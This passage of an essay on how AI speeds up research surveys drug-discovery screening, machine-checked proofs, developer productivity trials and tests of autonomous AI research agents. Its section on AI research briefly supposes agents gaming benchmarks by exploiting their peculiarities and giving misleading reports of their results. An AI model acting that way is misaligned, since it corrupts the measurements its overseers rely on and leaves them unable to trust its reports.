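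AI agents can now do this for many problems. They can also draft the specification, compare possible designs and, in some AI research projects, propose the ideas to test. Brooks's limit doesn't apply to a tool that does essential work. A modest speedup in specification and design can matter more than a large one in coding. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project and specification and design take the other 60%. If AI makes only the coding 20 times faster, the project becomes 1.6 times faster. If AI also makes specification and design 3 times faster, the project becomes 4.5 times faster.

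Brooks suggested that a tenfold gain might come from better designers. He thought the best designers were nearly ten times better than average ones, and that finding and training more of them was the most important thing the field could do. An AI system that designed as well as they do could give every team a great designer.

Current AI systems may not write very good code. The Next Web cites a study of more than 300,000 AI-written code changes, over 15% of which introduced at least one new problem. Most of these problems made the code harder to understand and change but did not stop it from working. The article gives no comparable figure for human programmers, so AI may be no worse than they are. Even so, a tool that writes code quickly can create accidental complexity for whoever has to change that code later.

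Some essential work also depends on answers from outside the design team. Clients have to try a prototype before they know whether they want it, however good the designer is. In AI research, many of these answers have to come from experiments.

The history of compilers and libraries, like that of chip design, is only weak evidence about tools that generate new ideas. EURISKO, an early tool of this kind, stalled, but it contained very little knowledge compared with a current language model. Past experience with automation has also misled people in both directions. Programmers in 1954 had seen only slow automatic systems, so they concluded that efficient coding would always need a person, and FORTRAN proved them wrong within three years. Anyone who then expected software design to be automated just as quickly would have been wrong for decades.

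## Drug discovery and mathematics, two fields with opposite costs of checking

When answers have to come from experiments, the pace of research depends on the time and money needed to test an idea. Drug discovery and mathematics are close to opposite extremes. A drug company needs years and a great deal of money because the final test is a trial in people, whereas a mathematician can now have a computer check a proof for very little money. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) also contrasts mathematics, where programs that generate and score many candidates have improved results on problems that had been open for decades, with biomedicine, where tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative.

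Drug discovery and mathematics have both recently become much faster at producing ideas, with very different results. The comparison is imperfect because drug companies also face regulators and competing products.

### Better tools and fewer drugs

Companies usually look for a drug by testing large numbers of compounds in the laboratory, then a few of them in animals, and finally one or two in people. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) recounts how the tools for the early steps have improved enormously. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods of synthesis let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. Automated screening then cut the cost of testing compounds against a protein to a tenth. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and working out a protein's structure with X-rays takes less than a thousandth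 of the labour it took 50 years earlier.

Over the same decades the industry produced fewer drugs for its money. In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a hundredfold fall over 60 years. They named the trend Eroom's law, "Moore" spelt backwards. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarises their finding. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell points out that the tools had improved about as fast as computer chips, and sequencing even faster.

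The 2012 paper proposed four causes. A new drug has to be better than all the effective older ones, many of which are now cheap. Regulators become more cautious after each safety problem and seldom relax. Companies got used to responding to competition by hiring and spending more. Finally, the industry overestimated how much fast laboratory methods would improve a drug's chances in people.

Only the last of these is about a bottleneck that moved. The first two raise the standard a drug has to meet, so they could reduce the number of drugs per dollar even if research itself had become more efficient. Eroom's law shows that an industry can speed up its early steps a thousandfold without producing more products per dollar, but it doesn't prove that the better tools were useless.

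The decline seems to have stopped around 2010. In 2020, Scannell and three other researchers reported a modest recovery and attributed much of it to better evidence, including from human genetics, about which biological targets matter in people. If they are right, cheap sequencing did eventually help, by improving companies' choice of what to test.

### Predictive validity

Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to explain how the tools could get so much better while the results got worse. The model depends on predictive validity, their term for how closely an early test's ranking of candidates matches the ranking from a later, more definitive test. They measure it as a correlation, where 1 means the laboratory test ranks compounds exactly as trials in people would and 0 means it does no better than chance.

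In the simplest version, each candidate has a score $Y$ in the laboratory and a true value $R$ in people. Both follow a bell curve, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The company takes a candidate forward if $Y$ is above a threshold $y_t$, and the drug works if $R$ is above another threshold $r_t$. The share of the chosen candidates that work is

$$P(R \ge r_t \mid Y \ge y_t)$$

Faster tests let a company be more selective. If it can test 10,000 compounds for every one it takes forward, it can set the threshold so high that only the best one passes.

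Suppose that one compound in 100 would work in people. The formula then gives these success rates for the compounds that a company takes forward:

| Correlation with results in people | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% | 15% |

A company that screens 1,000 compounds at a time using a test with a correlation of 0.5 succeeds 23% of the time. If it buys machines that screen ten times as many compounds with the same accuracy, its success rate rises to 35%. But if the faster test has a correlation of only 0.4, the rate is 21%, slightly worse than before. At 0.3, even a hundredfold increase in screening can't make up for the loss. Scannell and Bosley think many people in drug discovery would regard a difference of 0.1 as small and often couldn't detect it.

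Faster screening also helps less when the test is poor. Screening 100,000 compounds instead of 1,000 adds 23 percentage points at a correlation of 0.5, but only 7 at 0.3. Scannell and Bosley therefore advise companies to improve a test before speeding it up.

More tests are not a reliable substitute for a good one. In one example, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one working drug for every 14 candidates screened. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, find one for every 70, and more of the drugs they select fail. A second test can even make the selection worse if its results mostly match the first test's and have little to do with what happens in people.

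Scannell and Bosley suggest that the tests in use have become less predictive on average because companies stop using a reliable test once it has helped them find good drugs for a disease. The diseases that remain have poor tests. Alzheimer's is an example, since many drugs for it have worked in mice and failed in people. This is a plausible hypothesis, but companies rarely know how well their tests predict results in people, because they give people only the few compounds that passed.

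### A survey of 637 scientists

AI could raise the number of candidates again, this time by proposing them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, looked for signs of this in research generally. It combined 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models, a list of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey. According to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), the survey covered 637 researchers in the United States or Britain.

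The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of this time on more research. They also said they had more ideas than they could test, and Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards steps such as physical experiments and data collection.

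Checking AI's work uses up part of the time AI saves. Among scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the time saved on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Most of these scientists still have more time than they had before. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has more than five hours left.

The survey measures what scientists think has happened to their work, not how many discoveries they make. Hall notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A growing backlog means that ideas arrive faster than laboratories can test them, which could happen even if laboratories were testing more ideas than ever. As in drug screening, the value of a longer list of hypotheses depends on how well scientists can tell which are most likely to be right.

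Laboratory automation could shorten the queue, but Hall quotes James Zou, a Stanford researcher who builds AI systems for science, as saying that it mostly covers some kinds of chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate, and automated laboratories can be very expensive. Some AI companies see the same problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

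In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. In a survey of users, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They may be right, but so far AI has mainly helped them with work before or after an experiment.

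### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians have no experiments to wait for, but they do have to check that a proof is correct, which can be hard. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of Harald Helfgott, who in 2013 announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes (for example, 11 = 3 + 3 + 5). After corrections, the argument ran to more than 500 pages.

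A formal proof avoids the need to trust either the author or the reader. Mathematicians write it in a language such as Lean, using steps so basic that a computer can check them, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from what came before. For a long time, few proofs were formalized because experts had to translate them slowly by hand, and AI systems made too many mistakes to do it for them. As late as May 2026, Meta published formal versions of 26 textbooks that turned out to be full of errors.

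This changed within a few months. In early September, Anthropic used a large team of agents to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines of code. By 9 November it could do this in 30 hours, almost nine times faster. Helfgott's proof was formally verified a day later. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

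Checking was therefore a bottleneck in mathematics, and AI removed much of it almost as soon as it began to produce proofs in large numbers. One example is the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof on 26 October 2026. The company's models had found it on 18 October, and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. Mathematicians had worked on that problem for about 50 years before they solved it in three dimensions, as Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) reported.

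Inexpensive checking also keeps the cost of failure low. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, it had tried about 4,000 problems and fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all those it tried. They estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 worth of computing. At that price, a company can afford to fail 94% of the time, provided it can recognise the successes. In drug discovery, failures account for most of the cost of a new drug.

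Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. If someone mistranslates the problem, Lean may accept a valid proof of something else. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that 42% of OpenAI's results had a complete Lean certificate, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. Comparing the two statements still takes an expert, though it is usually far less work than reading a proof of several hundred pages.

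### The medallists' statement

Not all mathematicians welcomed this. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint statement, which one of them posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major open problems, but objected that mathematicians solve problems to understand mathematics better, and that a solution is only a proxy for that understanding.

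Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for finding new ideas, because people could hardly do one without the other. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the proof for years, until it was clear enough for a student's textbook. The medallists fear that AI breaks this connection because it can supply a correct answer without a proper explanation. The ideas in the proof will never be "fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop them. The medallists also worry that a large number of results that only establish whether statements are true or false could destroy good research topics before anyone has learned much from them.

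Over 7,000 people had signed the statement by 18 September, when Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) appeared. In one response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks that what counts as understanding changes over time. One of Nguyen's examples is the classification of finite simple groups. People wrote the whole proof, but no individual could fully absorb it. Interpreting an AI system's output may take many mathematicians, and Nguyen doesn't think this is necessarily a fault.

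Nguyen's point makes the change less new, but the change is just as large. The classification took decades, so mathematicians had time to absorb parts of it along the way, whereas OpenAI released 372 results in one day. OpenAI seems to accept that this is a problem, since it described its October manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

Whether AI has overcome the bottleneck in mathematics therefore depends on the goal of mathematics. AI has made the field much faster if the goal is correct answers to open problems, but if the goal is understanding, the bottleneck has moved to the people who read the proofs, and nobody has shown that they can read much faster than before.

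### Where AI research falls

AI research falls between the two fields in how easily its results can be checked. Its experiments run on computers, so an agent can start one without a laboratory or human volunteers, and another program can often score the result. Some of its results are almost as easy to check as those in mathematics. If an agent rewrites a program to run faster, a computer can time both versions and compare their outputs within minutes. But finding out whether a new training method improves a company's best model may take a full-size training run.

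AI companies therefore test most ideas on small models first, as drug companies test compounds in the laboratory before trying them on people. Small tests can mislead, because some methods work only on large models and others only on small ones.

The drug-screening model gives a rough idea of what this means for automation. Suppose that one idea in 100 would improve a leading model and that small tests have a correlation of 0.5 with full-size results. If agents test 10,000 ideas instead of 1,000 for each one that goes into a large run, the share of large runs that succeed rises from 23% to 35%. Ten times as many experiments then produce about 1.5 times as many successes. If the agents achieve this speed by using cruder tests with a correlation of 0.4, there is no gain. The true correlation could be much higher than either figure, and more testing would then help more.

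AI experiments are also noisy. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values end with slightly different scores. Suppose these scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, and a new method improves them by half a point. A researcher would need about 32 runs with each method before the difference was twice its standard error, a common standard for taking a result seriously. Agents can easily do 64 small runs, but no company would do 64 full-size ones. Repeating small runs makes the estimate of a method's effect on small models more precise, but it doesn't improve predictive validity, because the method may work differently on large models.

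Agents could even make the tests less predictive. If they try thousands of changes against the same benchmark, some will raise the score by exploiting its peculiarities without making the model more capable. The score then becomes less reliable just when the agents are relying on it most. Misleading reports from the agents would have a similar effect. Scannell and Bosley warn drug companies about a version of this problem, saying that faster testing is worthwhile only if it doesn't reduce validity much.

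AI companies have an important advantage over drug companies because they can find out how good their small tests are. A drug company can't give people thousands of compounds that failed in the laboratory just to check the laboratory results. But an AI company can use some computing power to train medium-sized models with a sample of the methods that did badly on small ones. If the methods rank differently at the two sizes, the company can look for a better small test, and agents could help with the search.

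Patel argues that a training method only has to work, whether or not anyone can explain it. That holds once the company has tried the method at full size. Before then, understanding may matter, because knowing why a method works is one of the few ways to judge whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one.

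## Trials and surveys of people who work with AI tools

AI companies automated coding before most other steps of research, and outsiders have measured it better than any other step. The strongest measurements come from randomised trials, which randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, and may save it for the tasks that suit it. Most of these trials studied ordinary software developers, not AI researchers, and tested tools that are now old.

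### METR's trial of 2025

The best-known trial found that AI made developers slower (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects. On average the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

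The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's models of early 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

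Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew well, probably because the AI could add little to their knowledge and lacked information about the project's unwritten conventions.

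This result covers 16 people using the tools of early 2025. One of them, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, found it plausible that AI had slowed the work down at first, but much harder to believe that the models released a few months later did. The same developer had kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial, worried that random assignment would rule out using AI on them. The finding that has held up best is that experienced people could be wrong about whether AI was helping them at all.

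### Why the second trial failed

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. It reported that the new developers took 4% less time, with a range that also includes zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. A cut in pay to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some developers also did other work while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

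Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can exclude most of the time AI saves. One developer avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose someone has one such job and ten ordinary jobs that take two hours each by hand, and AI cuts the time on the ordinary jobs by 4%. A trial of the ordinary jobs alone would show only that 4% saving. With the 20-hour job included, AI cuts the total from 40 hours to about 21, a saving of 47%.

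The direction of the bias is therefore fairly clear, and METR thinks the raw results are likely a lower bound on the gain. It also thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, which fits the change among those who returned. But the data are a poor guide to how large the gain was. The refusals are also some evidence of a gain, since people turned down money to keep using AI, but they could have had reasons other than speed. Some developers in the first trial said AI made the work less effortful, and people may prefer that even if they finish no sooner.

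### Company trials that found gains

Several trials before METR's found that AI helped. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) asked freelance developers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next lines of code, finished 55.8% faster.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with a harder task, in which Google asked 96 of its engineers to add a logging service to code they had not seen before. Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, the researchers estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a range from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase.

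The largest trials, reported in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), took place during everyday work. Microsoft, Accenture and a third company gave randomly chosen developers early access to Copilot in 2022 and 2023. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers review before adding them to the shared code. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, with an uncertainty range of roughly 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft's result was statistically significant by itself.

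METR's developers had newer and more capable tools than the developers in these trials, so better tools can't explain why these trials found gains and METR's found a loss. But the tasks were very different. A simple web server is a small, self-contained program, and the training data for AI models probably includes many like it. METR's developers were changing huge projects with strict standards.

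Experience also matters, though its effect differed between trials. At Microsoft, newer employees gained more than longer-serving ones. At Google, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more, but the trial was too small to be sure. Familiarity with the code may matter more than years in the profession. Google's engineers were experienced but new to the code, while the developers in METR's trial knew theirs better than almost anyone.

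The trials also measured different outcomes. METR's developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, so AI could not change what counted as a task. The number of pull requests can rise because people do more work or because they split the same work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues found no sign of worse code at Microsoft, where reviewers approved a larger share of changes. At Accenture, developers with Copilot compiled their code almost twice as often, but a smaller share of attempts succeeded, which looks more like trial and error than extra output.

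### From code to finished software

Code is only useful once someone has reviewed it and people are using the program. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of code suggestions, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

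| Measure | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of −3 in the CES function from the economic models. If the two inputs have equal weights, unlimited AI output could raise total output only about 1.3-fold.

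This is the clearest sign in ordinary software that the bottleneck has moved, but counting releases may overstate how much of the gain is lost. A team that releases monthly can put twice as much into each version without releasing more often. The study also looked at four app marketplaces, where new apps became more common but total use of new apps did not rise. New apps have to find customers, but that limit is less relevant to AI research because a company that finds a better training method will use it straight away.

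Faster coding can also slow later work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that didn't. The adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. The researchers' statistical model suggests that this messier code, a form of what Brooks calls accidental complexity, helped to slow the projects down.

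Most of these projects were small, and they adopted Cursor by March 2025. Later evidence suggests that the damage depends on how a team works. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that after projects with the least developed AI practices adopted agents, their code quality kept getting worse. In projects with better practices, code quality worsened at first and then partly recovered, with no loss of speed. Teams with better AI practices may also be more careful in other ways, so the practices may not explain the whole difference.

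### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed record of a whole organisation comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (changes added to the shared code) per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from before and after the announcement.

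The company reached its goal of doubling output in the tenth month. Developers produced about 12% more when they first used AI, and the gain grew with practice to about 50% under the study's strictest controls. The rest of the doubling may have had other causes. Splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the gain, because the added pull requests were larger than before. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of it. There was almost no gain in the company's older code, and the developers in METR's study had also found no benefit in their mature projects.

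Each reviewer's load doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers did not have to undo or repair a larger share of changes afterwards, although one would expect reviewers to miss more faults.

This company therefore did better than the GitHub figures suggest. Review became the next bottleneck, and the company got past it by shifting some of the checking from people to machines. It is uncertain whether that will last, because poor design can take years to cause trouble and the study followed the company for only ten months after the announcement. The company had also told its engineers to raise the number that the study measures.

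Reviewers elsewhere find the change to AI-assisted coding harder. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those asked, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards bigger questions, such as the design and purpose of the code, and 14% disagreed. Reviewers also complained that they were getting more and larger pull requests, from authors who took too little responsibility for them.

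Developers who used AI to review changes did not find it easier to keep up with the volume. The people with the most to review may be the most likely to try AI, so this doesn't show that AI review is useless. These developers reported more success with measures that moved the work back to the author, such as having the author check a change with AI before submitting it.

Some organisations are removing human review for certain changes. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a system introduced in spring 2026 that lets programmers add code changes that pass AI checks without waiting for a colleague's review. Programmers could choose to join early, so the rollout can't reliably show whether more faults get through.

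### METR's survey of technical workers

Surveys can cover newer tools and more kinds of work than trials, but they depend on people knowing how much AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

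People's speedup from AI can be larger than the gain in the value of their work, because AI changes which tasks they choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and spends the other 36 hours as before. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the researcher appears to be 3.9 times as fast. But the researcher would not have spent 120 hours on the website. If it is worth no more than 4 hours of the researcher's usual work, the week is no more valuable than it would have been without AI.

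METR suspects that surveys at Anthropic, whose staff reported roughly a fourfold gain, overstate productivity for this reason. Value is closer to what matters for AI progress but harder to judge, and METR found that people gave noticeably different answers to two questions meant to be equivalent.

Even the value figures may be too high. Respondents estimated that in March 2025 AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's first trial was under way at that time, and its developers believed they were getting a similar gain from AI when it was slowing them down. They were different people doing different work, but their mistake gives some reason to doubt the respondents' estimate.

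METR's own staff, who know that trial well, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond.

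A real gain of 1.4 to 2 times by early 2026 is still plausible. The second trial's raw results are probably too low and the survey's answers probably too high, so the true gain may well lie between them, a wide range that runs from almost no gain to a doubling.

### From one task to a whole laboratory

Suppose the higher figure is right, and AI doubles the value of every researcher's work at an AI company. If labour makes up a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed for OpenAI, and compute stays the same, the company's research effort rises by only about a quarter.

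A trial inside the company might not reveal this limit. If two researchers share enough chips for ten experiments a week, they might normally run five each. One gets an AI assistant, prepares experiments faster and now runs seven, which leaves three for the other. A trial comparing them would show the researcher with AI running more than twice as many experiments, even though the laboratory still runs ten in total. The same can happen with code review if developers with and without AI share reviewers, because both groups wait in the same queue and comparing them leaves out the delay.

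Trials can also miss benefits. If a researcher uses AI to build a tool that everyone adopts, the people working without AI get faster too, and the measured difference shrinks. Comparing how long people take to finish tasks also misses the experiments that agents run by themselves overnight. METR makes a similar point about its survey, which covers effects on individuals and so leaves out research that AI does on its own and changes in how a company organises its work.

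A company could avoid some of these problems by randomising whole teams, each with its own supply of chips. But even the largest AI companies have few teams to compare, and half the teams would have to agree to work without AI.

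## Tests of AI agents that do AI research on their own

To test how much research AI agents can do without people, researchers give an agent a problem, some computing power and a deadline, and then examine what it produces. Trials of people working with AI tools can't measure this. On some problems a computer can score the result, for example by timing a program. Others require a new method or an answer to an open question, which people have to judge. Agents do much better on problems that a computer can score.

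### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs. The models propose changes, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic in neural networks. This sped up an important operation in training Google's Gemini models by 23% and cut their total training time by 1%.

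Amdahl's law explains the difference. If running the operation at 1.23 times its old speed saved 1% of training time, the operation must have taken up about 5% of that time, so even an instant version would have saved only that much. Yet the operation was a significant target. Alexander Novikov, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces where a speedup will have as much impact as possible.

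A 1% saving is worth a lot of money to a company that trains models as large as Gemini, but it is small compared with the usual pace of software progress. In the OpenAI figures that Ho and Whitfill used, software efficiency roughly tripled each year. To match that pace, AlphaEvolve would need to produce a 1% gain about 110 times a year, or roughly every three days.

AlphaEvolve saved more labour than computing power. Google DeepMind says that optimising this kind of code used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. The results are easy to check because the new code has to give the same answers as the old.

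### Autoresearch

Changes to the training method itself are harder to test. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, which lets an agent work on the training code of a small language model. The agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better than before. It can run about a hundred experiments overnight.

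*Auto-research*, by the blogger adlrocha, describes a ten-and-a-half-hour session in which an agent improved the model's score by 2.82%. The biggest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Smaller batches allow more updates in a five-minute run, so this change might help less in a longer one. The agent also found that skilled programmers had left part of the model without regularisation, a standard way to limit how large its internal numbers grow.

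Karpathy also ran autoresearch for two days on a 12-layer model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. The improvements also worked on a 24-layer model, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Karpathy expects AI companies to do the same on a much larger scale. Fortune (2026) reports that he imagines a swarm of agents that tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. He calls this "just engineering" and says it can work for any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. That condition becomes harder to meet as the models get larger, because testing an idea on a larger model takes more compute.

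*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used Karpathy's setup to test newer models on nine goals, such as making the language model smaller or faster to train. Agents running Claude Opus 5 could run up to 100 experiments for each goal, with at most ten minutes of training in each. The best results reduced the model from 50 million parameters to 13 million and its training time from 600 seconds to 210. The rules allowed the new model to predict text slightly worse than the original, which made both gains easier.

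The agents changed the model's design as well as its settings. To make the model smaller, agents had it use the same layer several times, an idea that human researchers were also exploring. A conventional search program that could only change a fixed list of settings got no further than 26 million parameters and 510 seconds.

An AI agent can improve its own program. *AIDE* is a program that organises a language model's experiments, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares its versions from the start and end of a self-improvement run. On a benchmark of algorithm problems, the improved program raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model, above that of Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 running the original version. But on a benchmark of machine learning competitions, Fable 5 did no better with the improved program than with the original,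 within the margin of error. The run improved how AIDE used language models but left the models themselves unchanged.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The fairest comparisons with people come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. An AI agent shares credit with a person for four of these records. METR rated the ideas behind those four as shallow or moderate, much like the ideas behind other recent records. One of the agents discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

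Training-speed records leave out failed attempts and costs, so in July METR had six agents start from a record set in March and gave each up to $10,000 for AI use and experiments. METR estimated that it costs people very roughly $2,500 to make training 1% faster, based on interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make gains, but these disappeared when METR tested them again.

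On these figures, Opus 4.8 kept up with people until it had spent about $3,300 and then fell behind. If a 1% gain instead costs people $10,000, it would have kept up until $14,400. METR's setup was also wasteful, with experiments making up 70–90% of most agents' costs. An earlier METR test in 2024 found a similar pattern over time, with agents beating human experts when both had two hours but trailing them after eight.

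Newer agents seem to keep making progress for longer. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) tested 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. In its best run, Fable 5 closed about 41% of that gap after a day and 82% after nearly nine days. GPT-5.5 closed only 8%. A few months earlier, Intology's *NanoGPT-Bench* found that agents recovered just 9.3% of human progress.

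Prime Intellect's result does not mean that Fable 5 is nearly as inventive as the people who set the record. No agent found a fundamentally new method, and all the successful ingredients resembled ones already in the research literature. Easy gains were also much more common in Prime Intellect's version than in METR's, because its agents started from a well-tuned but fairly ordinary training program, while METR's started from one that people had been improving for almost two years.

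### Whether the gains carry over to larger models

Some gains have held up after a modest increase in scale. Changes that Karpathy's agent found on a 12-layer model also worked on a 24-layer one. In Chen and colleagues' study, a new search combined and adapted the agents' earlier discoveries into a model that trained for an hour instead of ten minutes. That model predicted unseen text about 2% better than a reference model of the same size. But it was still small, and a leading company's training run takes weeks or months.

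The speedrun is a small contest, but it has produced at least one idea that works on very large models. Human participants, not AI agents, invented Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training, and the developers of the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it.

The agents' own discoveries look less useful for other models. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes in METR's test and described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer would have accepted changes responsible for 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest, such as freezing part of the model just before the end of training, were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target. Prime Intellect also isn't confident that methods from this kind of speedrun would work at scale.

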